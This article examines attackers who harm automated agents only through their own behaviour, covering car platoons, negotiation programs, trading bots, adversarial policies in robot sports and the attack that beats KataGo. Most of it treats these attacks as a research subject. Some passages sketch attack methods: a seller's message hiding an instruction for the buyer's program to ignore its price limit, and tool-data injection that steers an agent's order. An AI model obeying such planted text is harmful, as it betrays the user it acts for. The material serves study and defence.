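# Attackers who act only through their own behaviour: realistic threat models for vehicle platoons, automated negotiation and electronic markets

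## Agents, observations and adversarial inputs

Automated agents now drive cars, negotiate and trade alongside other parties, some of whom may want them to fail. Such an attacker rarely has access to the agent's electronics, so it usually has to provoke a bad response through its own behaviour. For example, a driver on a motorway can disrupt the automated cars behind without tampering with their radar, software or radio, by repeatedly braking lightly and speeding up in a steady rhythm. The car directly behind uses adaptive cruise control, which brakes and accelerates automatically to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. It brakes when the gap shrinks and accelerates when the front car speeds up. At some rhythms, its speed varies more than the front car's, and the speed of a third car, also automated, varies more still.

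Tests on real cars show that followers can magnify even an innocent slow-down. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) lined up seven identical production cars on adaptive cruise control behind a lead car that slowed quickly from 50 mph to 44. Each follower braked harder than the car ahead of it. By the end of the line the 6 mph dip had grown to 25 mph, and the last car fell below its system's minimum operating speed, which returned control to the driver. The line was not string stable, the term engineers use when a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next. Those cars were 2018 models, but Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, reviewed the later experiments and concluded that commercial systems are still not string stable, because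 manufacturers tune them for comfort, which makes them slow to respond.

Gunter and colleagues tested a single slow-down with no malicious intent. Work on deliberate attacks is mostly theoretical. Dadras (2019), in *Security of Vehicular Platooning*, analysed a mathematical model in which one hostile car makes a line of automated cars oscillate "solely through malicious movement", without interfering with communication between them. The hostile car also rewrites its own control law, which an ordinary driver cannot do, but it does not alter the other cars' systems.

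### Agents, policies and learning

In the vocabulary of the field the follower is an agent: something that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Everything it receives as input at a given moment is its observation, and the rule that turns observations into actions is its policy. When somebody attacks the agent, it becomes the victim. None of these words implies much intelligence. The policy of a car on adaptive cruise control fits on one line, at least in the approximation that Gunter and colleagues fitted to their test cars:

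acceleration = k₁ × (s − η − T × v) + k₂ × (u − v)

Here s is the gap to the car ahead, u is that car's speed and v is the follower's own speed. The constant η is the gap the follower would keep at a standstill, and T is the time gap it tries to hold while moving. The gains k₁ and k₂ set how strongly it reacts to an error in the gap and to a difference in speed. The full model also delays s and u slightly, because sensors take time to measure them. In the version fitted to the cars in the eight-vehicle test, if the lead car suddenly slows by 6 mph, the follower brakes at roughly 0.9 metres per second squared a little under a second later.

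The observation in this example consists of three numbers, and the front driver controls each to a different degree. The driver chooses their own speed u directly, within the limits of the brakes and engine. The gap s changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two speeds, so the driver can change it only gradually. The driver can affect the follower's speed v only through the follower's reactions.

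Engineers write a cruise-control rule by hand, but many other agents learn their policies through reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, a numerical reward scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over time. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) defines a policy as a function from states to actions, or from states to a probability for each possible action. (A state is a full description of the situation; an observation may show only part of it.) In deep reinforcement learning, that function is a neural network, and training sets its weights. The paper's network for the video game Pong takes in the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels (28,224 numbers in total), and outputs a probability for each available action. Nobody can read such a policy the way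 they would read the cruise-control formula, so its designers know it mainly from how it performs in the situations they have tried.

Developers often freeze a model's weights after training. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that this is standard practice in safety-critical systems, because a model that keeps learning after its safety checks could develop new faults. Freezing the weights also gives the attacker a target that does not adapt.

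### Adversarial examples and the bounded perturbation

Much of what researchers know about attacking learned systems comes from image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) repeats an earlier definition of an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. In the paper's illustration, an attacker adds an imperceptible pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the classifier labels the result a gibbon.

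To study such attacks mathematically, researchers need a definition of "faint", and the usual one runs as follows. Let x be the original image, y its correct label and C the classifier. The attacker looks for a new image x′ such that

C(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change, and ε is the attacker's budget. The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. Under the ℓ∞ norm, only the largest change to any single pixel matters, so the attacker may alter every pixel slightly. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and an attacker can use that budget to alter a few pixels heavily. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line distance.

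Invisible changes to an image can have such a large effect partly because the model has so many inputs. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the products. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, raises the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. With 10,000 inputs, weights of average size 1 and an ε of 0.001, the score rises by 10. Neural networks often behave almost linearly over surprisingly large ranges of input. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that needs little computation, therefore treats the network as linear around the current image and uses the gradient of the error (how fast the error changes with each pixel) in place of the weights.

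Huang and colleagues extended this assumption from classifiers to agents that act. They trained policies for four Atari games with three learning algorithms and let an attacker alter each screen image on its way from the game to the policy. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 (an ℓ∞ bound), on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, cut the agent's score by half or more. Perturbations computed on one policy usually also harmed another policy trained for the same game, though less severely, so the attacker did not need access to the target policy. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), submitted independently to the same workshop, also found that very small perturbations fool such policies.

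Two details of the Atari experiments show how much access the attacker is assumed to have. Converting the image to the ordinary 8-bit format erases the perturbations of size 0.001. No screen or camera working in that format could deliver them, so the attacker has to write directly into the numbers that the network receives. In Pong, the best perturbation under an ℓ₁ budget was to paint a second, fake ball below the real one, which made the policy miss the real ball and lose the point. An opposing player could not add a second ball to the screen, although it could send the real one to awkward places.

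Most later work on attacking reinforcement-learning agents kept the norm bound, as Gleave and colleagues recount. They also note that some image researchers had already called it a convenient approximation, since a real attacker can make a new picture and need not stay close to an old one. The bound has a different problem for agents in shared environments, where it does not match the changes a participant can make. A pedestrian can change what an automated car's camera records, but only in physically possible ways, and cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. The norm bound forbids large changes that a participant could easily cause, such as by stepping into the road, but permits tiny ones that no participant could cause by acting. It remains a reasonable model for an attacker who has broken into a sensor.

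### What the victim observes in three settings

A platoon is a group of vehicles that travel close together under coordinated control. *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons* (2025) describes these vehicles as exchanging information in real time to keep the gaps small. A car on plain adaptive cruise control reads its own speed from a speedometer and typically uses radar to measure the distance and speed of the car ahead. Vehicles with a radio link receive more information. According to Dadras, a car equipped for the American short-range standard broadcasts its location, speed and acceleration several times a second to others within a few hundred metres. In some designs each car also reacts to the one behind it, so influence travels in both directions along the line. The victim's own speed reading comes from its own instruments, the gap and relative speed depend on both its motion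 and its neighbour's, and the radio messages come entirely from others. A participant that drives erratically but reports its speed honestly therefore changes all of these except the victim's own speed reading, without falsifying anything. A car that lies about its own speed is harder to classify because it falls on the border between behaviour and tampering. *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles* (Wang, Shang and Stern, 2024) models clearer tampering, in which attackers override a car's control commands or feed false values into its sensor measurements.

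In automated negotiation, the victim might be a program that buys supplies for a company. Its observation includes the terms under discussion, the offers made so far and, if the system allows free conversation, the text of the other side's messages. Its owner also gives it private information, typically the highest price it may pay and perhaps a deadline. The counterpart produces a large share of the observation. It can open with an absurd price, concede slowly, repeat itself or claim that another buyer is waiting, and each of these moves reaches the victim exactly as sent. The counterpart cannot raise the victim's price limit or change the victim's earlier offers. An attacker who can send text has far more options than one who can only control a car's speed, because a message can contain almost anything, whereas speed is one number that changes smoothly.

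On an electronic exchange, the victim is a trading program that mainly observes the limit order book, the public list of unfilled buy and sell orders by price and size. It usually also receives a record of recent trades, and it knows its own holdings and open orders. Other participants supply nearly everything in the book, but an attacker is only one of them. Gleave and colleagues note that an attacker can send orders to the exchange, which then appear in the victim's data feed, but cannot modify what the victim sees of a third party's orders. If the book shows offers to buy 300 shares at a given price, the attacker can raise the total to 400 by adding an order for 100. To lower it to 200, the attacker would have to sell 100 shares to the people who placed those orders, at a real cost, or give them some reason to withdraw. Other traders also react to the book, so an order can change the victim's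 observation a second time through their responses.

### Zero-sum and general-sum games

Whether a loss indicates a fault in the victim depends on how the parties' interests relate. Game theory has terms for describing these relationships. It defines a game as any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' actions as well as its own.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In a simplified penalty kick, the kicker shoots left or right, the goalkeeper dives left or right, and the keeper saves the shot if both pick the same side. A goal counts +1 for the kicker and −1 for the keeper, and a save counts the reverse. A kicker who picks a side by tossing a fair coin scores half the time on average, whatever the keeper does. If a keeper holds a kicker to one goal in five, the kicker must have a habit that the keeper has found, since tossing a coin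 would have scored more often.

In a general-sum game, one party's gain need not be the other's loss, and the parties may have interests in common. For example, two cars reach a point where two lanes merge. The car that goes first gets 2 and the car that gives way gets 1. If both wait, each gets 0, and if both go, they collide and each gets −10. If one driver is known never to give way, the other car does best to yield and get 1. A driver can therefore exploit the other car even though that car's policy contains no error that better training would remove. Gleave and colleagues restricted their experiments to zero-sum games because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a game such as driving.

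Bargaining is similar. If a buyer values a machine at 100 and the seller would accept as little as 60, any price in between gives them a joint gain of 40, while failing to agree gives them nothing. They compete over the price but both want a deal, so a stubborn seller can push even a well-designed buyer towards 100. On an exchange, two speculators who bet against each other on the next price movement are playing a zero-sum game, apart from fees, while a fund that needs cash today and a dealer willing to wait may both gain from a trade. A loss to a hostile counterpart is therefore much stronger evidence of a defect in the losing agent when two speculators trade than when a fund trades with a dealer.

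## What an attacker can change by acting, and what it cannot

The penalty kick and the merging lanes each involved a single choice. An attack on a cruise controller or a trading program takes many steps, and each step changes the situation for the next. The standard model of such encounters is the Markov game, and Gleave and colleagues built their threat model on its two-player form.

### The game and the fixed victim

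A two-player Markov game consists of

M = (S, (A_α, A_ν), T, (R_α, R_ν)),

where α marks the adversary and ν the victim. S is the set of possible states, and A_α and A_ν are the actions open to each player. The transition function T takes the current state and both players' actions and gives the probability of each possible next state. R_α and R_ν are the players' rewards. On the motorway, the state holds the positions and speeds of the two cars, the actions are braking and accelerating, and T is the physics of moving cars.

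The adversary can affect this model only through its actions, A_α. It cannot directly edit the victim's observation or change the physics. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the same restriction for its attacker, which cannot modify the victim's observations, actions, rewards or internal mechanisms.

Gleave and colleagues then hold the victim's policy π_ν fixed. A victim that never changes its rule is, from the attacker's side, one more part of the environment, so the game reduces to a decision problem with a single player (a Markov decision process, or MDP):

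M_α = (S, A_α, T_α, R′_α), with T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν) and a_ν drawn from π_ν(· | s).

The new transition function T_α includes the victim's behaviour. When the front driver brakes, the follower responds according to its rule, both cars move, and the driver sees a new gap. To the driver, the traffic behind responds to the pedal in a regular way. The same substitution turns the reward R_α into R′_α, and the attacker looks for the policy that maximises the expected sum of γᵗR_α over all steps t, where the discount factor γ (usually a little below 1) makes later rewards count for less.

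The attacker cannot calculate a solution to this problem, even with a perfect knowledge of physics, because T_α depends on a policy whose inner workings it cannot see. It has to experiment, which makes the attack an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Gleave and colleagues give their adversary black-box access, letting it play against the victim as often as it likes and watch what the victim does. That is far more access than a driver gets by meeting a car for five minutes, but closer to what a driver could get by buying the same model and practising. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), which attacks teams of learned agents, notes that an adversarial policy found against one manufacturer's system exposes everyone who uses that system.

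The equations above also assume that both players see the whole state, which real participants rarely do. *SUB-PLAY* drops this assumption and still gets a similar reduction. Once the victim team's joint policy is fixed, only the attacker's side has decisions left to make, though it must make them with partial information. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) gives its adversary the full state during training in simulation, but during the attack the adversary must rely on its own past observations.

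*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker who tampers with the victim's states, observations, actions or rewards also faces an MDP. The attacker's problem is therefore mathematically much the same in both threat models, and the models differ in which actions are available. An attacker limited to its own behaviour can brake at 8 metres per second squared, for example, while one who tampers with inputs can replace the speed reading with zero.

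### Reachable observations

The action list determines which observations the attacker can cause. An observation is reachable in k steps from a given state if it could occur k steps later under at least one policy the attacker can carry out. The set of reachable observations also depends on the attacker's time and resources, and on the victim, whose reactions affect what the victim sees next.

It helps to split the observation into three parts:

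o = (o_self, o_attacker, o_others).

The victim observes its own state, such as its speed or holdings (o_self), what the attacker's conduct sets directly (o_attacker), and what third parties set (o_others). Gleave and colleagues use P for o_attacker. In their simulated sumo matches, it consists of the positions of the adversary's joints, 24 numbers for a humanoid body and 15 for a four-legged one. The attacker can change o_self and o_others only indirectly, for instance by provoking a reaction. Some readings, such as the gap between two cars, belong to more than one of these categories.

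Suppose the front car travels at 30 m/s (about 67 mph) and can brake at 8 m/s², and the follower's sensor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds. Between readings, the front car can slow by at most 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 m/s, which leaves it ½ × 8 × 0.1² = 0.04 m behind where it would otherwise be. An attacker who can edit the readings could report a speed of 0 m/s in the same interval.

| Time spent braking | Lowest speed the driver can show | Distance lost compared with steady driving |
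|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 29.2 m/s | 0.04 m |
| 0.5 s | 26 m/s | 1 m |
| 1 s | 22 m/s | 4 m |
| 3.75 s | 0 m/s | 56 m |

The driver can also show the follower a stationary car, but the car takes 3.75 seconds to stop. In that time the follower takes 37 readings of the car slowing down and has time to respond to them.

The braking limits also show how poorly the norm bound matches what a participant can do. An editor who may shift the speed reading by at most 0.5 m/s can report 30.5 m/s and then 29.5 m/s a tenth of a second later, which would require braking at 10 m/s², more than this car can manage. The driver can bring the true reading down from 30 to 22 m/s within a second, a change sixteen times the editor's limit. Each attacker can produce readings that the other cannot, so proving that a controller tolerates every 0.5 m/s error in its readings does little to show how it copes with a hostile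 driver.

The driver's observations also agree with one another. When the front car slows, the radar shows a lower speed and a gap that closes at the matching rate. An attacker who edits only the speed reading could show a car that has stopped while the gap stays the same, although a more careful attacker could alter both readings to match. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that an adversarial policy does not change the transition function. A monitor that checks the victim's observations against the laws of motion will find no errors because the observations are accurate.

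These limits come from the car's inertia. Orders and messages have no inertia, so an attacker who can act only through its own behaviour is constrained much more tightly on the road than on an exchange or in a negotiation.

### Why attackers often cannot edit inputs

The claim that a real attacker usually has to act, and cannot edit, rests on three premises. None of them holds everywhere.

One limit on an attacker who acts only through their own behaviour is that they have no access to the channel between the world and the victim's policy. Liu and colleagues give the example of an air traffic control radar, where an attacker who wants to change the readings might have to physically tamper with the sensor or break into the communication system, either of which can take considerable effort. The literature on input editing assumes this access from the start. The survey *Enhancing Security in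 Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the threat model as assuming that the attacker can directly access or indirectly infer the agent's observation channels.

I think designers should also plan for attackers who edit inputs, because attackers do break into channels. AI agents that can find and exploit software flaws may make break-ins easier. An intrusion that works on one car may also work on every car with the same software, whereas a hostile driver has to be on the road where the damage occurs. But the risk of break-ins gives much less support to the norm bound, since someone who can overwrite a radar reading has little reason to change it only slightly and may prefer to command the brakes.

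In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the altered version to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. They grant that subtlety can help an attacker, for instance by providing deniability or delaying detection. But such an attacker can still make a more obvious change if the subtle one fails.

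Another premise is that much of the data is authenticated or public, so that tampering would show. A digital signature lets the receiver check that a message came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since. If an exchange sends everyone the same feed, a doctored copy is easy to expose, provided somebody compares copies. These protections do not cover changes made after the data is checked. The adversary in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, intercepts sensor data just before the policy runs. A signature also does not show that a message is true, so even where authentication works, an attacker can send false or provocative messages under its own name.

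The remaining premise, that the attacker cannot change third parties' behaviour, is weaker than it looks where anyone can join. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker controls nobody on the victim's side and no outsiders, but it may add its own agents, which take no direct part in the victim's task. To the victim, these agents look like bystanders. An attacker with several cars or trading accounts can likewise move part of o_others into o_attacker.

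An attacker can also take over a third party. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) describes an attacker who picks one member of a team and perturbs that member's observation until it chooses a harmful action. This is an input-editing attack on that member, but its teammates observe its harmful behaviour accurately and face the same problem that a behaviour-only attacker would pose. A threat model therefore has to specify the victim, because the type of attack depends on which agent is the victim.

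Together, the premises support the word "usually", and Gleave and colleagues claim no more than that. The case is strongest for an outsider facing a well-protected system whose other participants are hard to imitate or recruit, and weak for an insider or for a fleet with one exploitable flaw in its shared software. Even in the weak cases, an attacker who has broken in can still drive, bid and talk like anyone else, so a system defended against editing still needs a defence against attacks through behaviour.

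### Borderline cases

In most doubtful cases, an attack can be classed as behaviour-only if the observation accurately records what others did or sent, and the attacker could have caused that observation with only an ordinary participant's access. This classification does not depend on whether the action is legal or honest.

A sticker on a road sign passes the first test, since the camera faithfully records a sign with a sticker on it. Whether it passes the second depends on what counts as taking part. Driving does not include handling roadside objects, and *SUB-PLAY*, for example, does not allow its attacker to manipulate the environment. The sticker is therefore best classed as tampering with the environment, which falls outside the behaviour-only model unless the threat model adds such actions to those the attacker can take. The behaviour-only model already covers a pedestrian who walks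 past in a shirt printed with a road sign, a case Gilmer and colleagues raise.

A threat model that allows tampering with the environment should also include crude tampering. Gilmer and colleagues note that knocking a stop sign over or putting a bag over it takes less effort and expertise than designing a subtle sticker, and works in any light and from any angle. The sticker may also have to work for longer than laboratory tests suggest. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested commercial systems and found that they commonly store a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack must prevent detection at every moment when the sign could be stored.

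A false radio message sent under the attacker's own valid credentials is harder to classify. Suppose a car broadcasts that it is braking while it holds its speed. The message arrives exactly as the car sent it, and every member of the platoon is entitled to send messages about itself. Under the definition used here, the attack is behaviour-only, even if the attacker had to modify its own transmitter, because it doesn't tamper with anyone else's equipment or messages. Engineers would also call it false data injection, a term that covers false values in a communication channel regardless of who puts them there. An attack that impersonates another car or changes its messages fails the second test.

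This classification complicates the threat model. An attacker can immediately report a speed of 0 m/s by radio, so the limits in the braking example do not apply to radio messages. A threat model that permits such messages has to list them separately from movement, or its reachable set will be far too small. If the follower has radar and uses it, it can still measure the attacking car's true speed.

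Hiding an instruction in a negotiation message is also a behaviour-only attack. Suppose a seller's offer contains a line telling the buyer's program to ignore its price limit. The text reaches the program unaltered, and any counterpart could have typed it. The attack works if the program treats the other side's words as commands. *PIPES* (2026) studies a related attacker who cannot change the user's request, the agent's instructions or its tools, but controls one field in the data that a tool returns. In its running example, a user asks an agent to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant, and the attacker uses the descriptive tags in one restaurant's listing to steer the order to that restaurant. A restaurant that writes its own tags is acting as a participant, whereas someone who breaks into the platform to rewrite another restaurant's tags is editing inputs, even though the agent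 might receive the same words.

When a seller falsely claims that another buyer is waiting, the victim's inputs are intact, because it receives an accurate record of a false statement. A buyer that believes everything it reads has a poor policy. Economists call such communication cheap talk. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as costless and non-binding, with no direct effect on payoffs and no way to enforce truthfulness, and notes that it can still inform when the parties' interests are sufficiently aligned.

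A trader who places an order intending to cancel it creates a false impression of wanting the deal. However, until the order is cancelled, another trader can accept it, and the attacker then has to buy or sell at that price. This risk limits how large an order the attacker can afford to show and for how long. The order book lists the order correctly, and any participant could have placed it, so the attack is behaviour-only even where the law forbids it as spoofing.

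### Models between editing and acting

Some threat models give the attacker only limited write access. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022), the adversary can only append messages to the victim's observation. Instead of the environment's observation o, the victim receives (o, m), where a fixed rule chosen by the adversary determines m. The adversary cannot hide any part of o, influence the environment's dynamics or the rewards, add randomness, see the victim's actions or read its parameters.

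This attacker is weaker than a hostile driver in most respects. The driver can cause a collision, while the appended message m has an effect only if the victim reacts to it, and the victim would lose nothing by ignoring it. However, the message can jump from any value to any other within its own slot, which a car's speed cannot do. The model fits a participant who controls a channel that the victim reads but does not need. It fits braking badly, because a follower that ignored the speed of the car ahead would hit it.

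Liu and colleagues instead weaken the attacker by giving it only partial control of the agent it acts through, as when a hijacked machine resists. At each step the agent follows the adversarial policy with probability p and its normal policy otherwise. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, they prove that the attack changes the victim's expected total discounted reward by at most 2p/(1 − γ)². The bound shows that an attacker with very little control can do only limited harm, but it is loose over long horizons, as they acknowledge. With γ = 0.99, the victim's total cannot exceed 100, while the bound is 20,000p, so the bound is informative only if the attacker controls fewer than one step in 200.

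Other work varies what the attacker knows without changing what it can do. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries for a simulated football game that could also read the target's internal state. Those that saw the target's network activations did as well after 5 million training steps as an ordinary black-box adversary did after 50 million. The extra knowledge helped them find damaging moves sooner but did not give them any new moves on the pitch.

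An attacker can also know little about the victim and still write to its inputs. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) knows the victim only from recordings of the task performed safely, which need not show the victim. Yet it reads the robot's observation at every control step and replaces it with a perturbed one. "Black-box" in a paper's title therefore describes only what the attacker knows, and the attacker may still be able to write to the victim's inputs.

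### Input editing in current research

Much new work still assumes that the attacker can edit the data an agent receives. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that rely on a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of their actions. The attacker may change every pixel of each image the agent observes, up to a fixed bound, but does not alter the environment, the rewards or the model's parameters. The paper introduces an automated search for the most damaging settings, which reuses attacks that worked on similar tasks and refines them by trial. Across 26 Atari games and 20 simulated control tasks, the search found stronger attacks than the methods it was compared with. A normalised measure of lost reward rose from 0.497 to 1.034 on the Atari games and from 0.319 to 0.682 on the control tasks.

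These numbers measure how badly such agents can fail when someone alters their images, and how far a weak test can overstate their robustness, but not what another participant could achieve through its own actions. The tasks partly explain the choice of threat model, since a benchmark built for one agent has no opponent for the attacker to control.

In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) explicitly restrict their adversary to altering what the agent observes, not the true state. A hostile driver instead changes the true state, which the agent still observes accurately. They assign each true observation a cell of slightly perturbed versions that still depict the same state, and call a world model robust if its predictions stay the same throughout a cell. When a driver brakes, the world moves into a different cell, where the model should predict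 something different. A world model could therefore meet this standard perfectly and still guide an agent that a hostile driver can lead into a crash.

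## Evidence that behaviour alone can defeat a trained agent

A hostile driver can put an automated car in unusual situations without touching its sensors, but this matters only if well-trained agents fail in the situations an opponent can create. The best-known evidence that they do comes from simulated sports. In the paper that introduced the threat model, Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that control jointed robot bodies in a physics simulator. A different team, led by Trapit Bansal, had trained these agents and published their weights in 2018.

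The agents had learned by self-play, in which two agents practise against each other and each faces a harder opponent as both improve. They trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. In principle this should make an agent hard to exploit, because any habit an opponent can punish loses the agent points during training.

Each agent observes the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shoot-out. In the two sumo games, one with humanoid bodies and one with four-legged "ants", an agent wins if it is still standing when its opponent falls.

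Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train its victim. Training an adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It received no separate reward for confusing the victim.

The adversary trained as a blocker in *You Shall Not Pass* drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of its matches, compared with 47% for the normal blocker, which had trained alongside the runner. The goalkeepers in *Kick and Defend* learned something similar. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) describes a penalty in which the keeper lies down and wriggles its legs, and the striker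 shuffles sideways, waves an arm and falls over.

These win rates also show that self-play had left the runner with a weakness. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its policy if the other keeps its policy fixed. If the runner and its usual blocker had been in equilibrium, no other blocker could have won more than 47% of matches against that runner.

The sumo results are less impressive. The adversary loses at once if it falls over, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three humanoid victims fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of matches, less than the best normal opponent managed. The victims had also trained under a more lenient rule. In the original game, a player who fell before the opponent touched it got a draw, but Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss.

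### A victim that cannot see its opponent

The adversary might win because its body, lying on the track, gets in the way, or because it has learned to block better, if awkwardly. To rule out these explanations, Gleave and colleagues took the same runner, with the same weights, and froze the part of its observation that holds the opponent's joint positions, so that its network always received the coordinates of a typical starting pose. The opponent's body stayed on the track and could still obstruct the runner.

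| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

Masking the runner's view of its opponent makes it lose more often to the normal blocker, as expected, but removes nearly all its losses to the adversary. If the adversary had won by obstruction, the masked runner would have kept losing to it. If masking had improved the runner in general, the normal blocker would have won less often. The remaining explanation is that seeing the adversary's body makes the runner's policy produce bad movements. This is the most important experiment in the paper, because the win rates alone could not distinguish an attack through observations from a strange but effective way of blocking. The contrast is clearest in *You Shall Not Pass*, though Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in the other games.

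The result would be impossible for an ideally rational agent, which can always ignore unhelpful information and so is never harmed by having more of it. Extra information can harm a trained network. The network learned to use the opponent's position because that helped against its training opponents, and it keeps using the position even when it has become misleading.

### Training the victim against its attacker

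An obvious defence is to continue training the victim against the adversary. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. But the runner then did worse against the normal blocker, by an amount that depended on its training opponents. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play the normal blocker. Another runner trained against both kinds of opponent, in equal shares according to AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020). It lost 57% of its matches against the normal blocker, up from 48% before the extra training.

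The researchers then repeated the attack against the retrained runners, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They also beat the original runner. The first adversary had won without contact, but the new ones lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that the retraining protects against attacks that work by confusing the victim, and they may be right. Tripping is a recognisable way to block a runner, and losing to it is a more ordinary fault than falling over at the sight of a body on the floor. However, the second round of training could also have missed a confusing pose that still works.

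### Programs that play Go better than any human

These humanoid robots are not very good athletes, so such attacks might work only on weak agents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on a much stronger victim, KataGo, which was the best publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and they capture groups of stones that have no adjacent empty points left. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at a superhuman level beyond 128 visits.

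The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any player. During training, however, it had more access than the robot adversaries. It could run KataGo's network on any position, without seeing the weights, and used this to predict KataGo's replies in its own search. Its network started out random and would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win. Once it could beat the final network, they gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

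Their first successful adversary exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. It took a corner, scattered stones elsewhere and induced KataGo to pass too early. Under the computer rules KataGo was trained and configured to use, the scattered stones prevented it from counting most of its territory. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, although it was one move away from losing by about 86. The researchers trained this adversary only against KataGo without search. Against KataGo at 8 visits, the adversary still won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15% when it used an approximation that needed less computation. One can dismiss the attack as a scoring trick, and a hard-coded rule against early passing stopped it completely.

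Wang and colleagues added that rule to KataGo and trained another adversary, which found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. The adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring for much of this time but doesn't, apparently because its network misjudges groups that form a loop. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

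| KataGo's search before each move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

These figures are for KataGo without the extra passing rule, so the adversary does not depend on a side effect of that rule. The bottom rows are based on few games, and the 72% could easily be off by ten points in either direction. Still, 10 million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, far more search than anyone uses in normal play.

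The win rates give a lower bound on exploitability, a measure of how far a policy falls short of safe play. In a zero-sum game it is

exploitability(π_ν) = max over π_α of U_α(π_α, π_ν) − v*,

where U_α is the attacker's expected result against the victim's policy and v* is what the attacker would get if both sides played optimally. Nobody can compute the maximum in a game with around 10¹⁷² positions, but any particular adversary shows that it is at least so large. If the players share the two colours equally, optimal play earns each of them half the wins. An adversary that wins 97.3% therefore puts KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits at 47 percentage points or more, out of a possible 50.

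The adversary, which used about 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo, beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, a novice player and one of the researchers, won convincingly against it. The test was somewhat unfair to the adversary, which chose its moves on the assumption that its opponent was KataGo. Even so, a player that loses to a novice and beats a program far above the best professionals must be winning through a specific weakness in the program rather than through greater overall skill.

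Another member of the team, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program then available on a public Go server. He also won after giving it a head start of up to nine stones, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading programs, including FineArt and ELF OpenGo. The trained adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it still predicted KataGo's moves and could not adapt to a new opponent as humans could.

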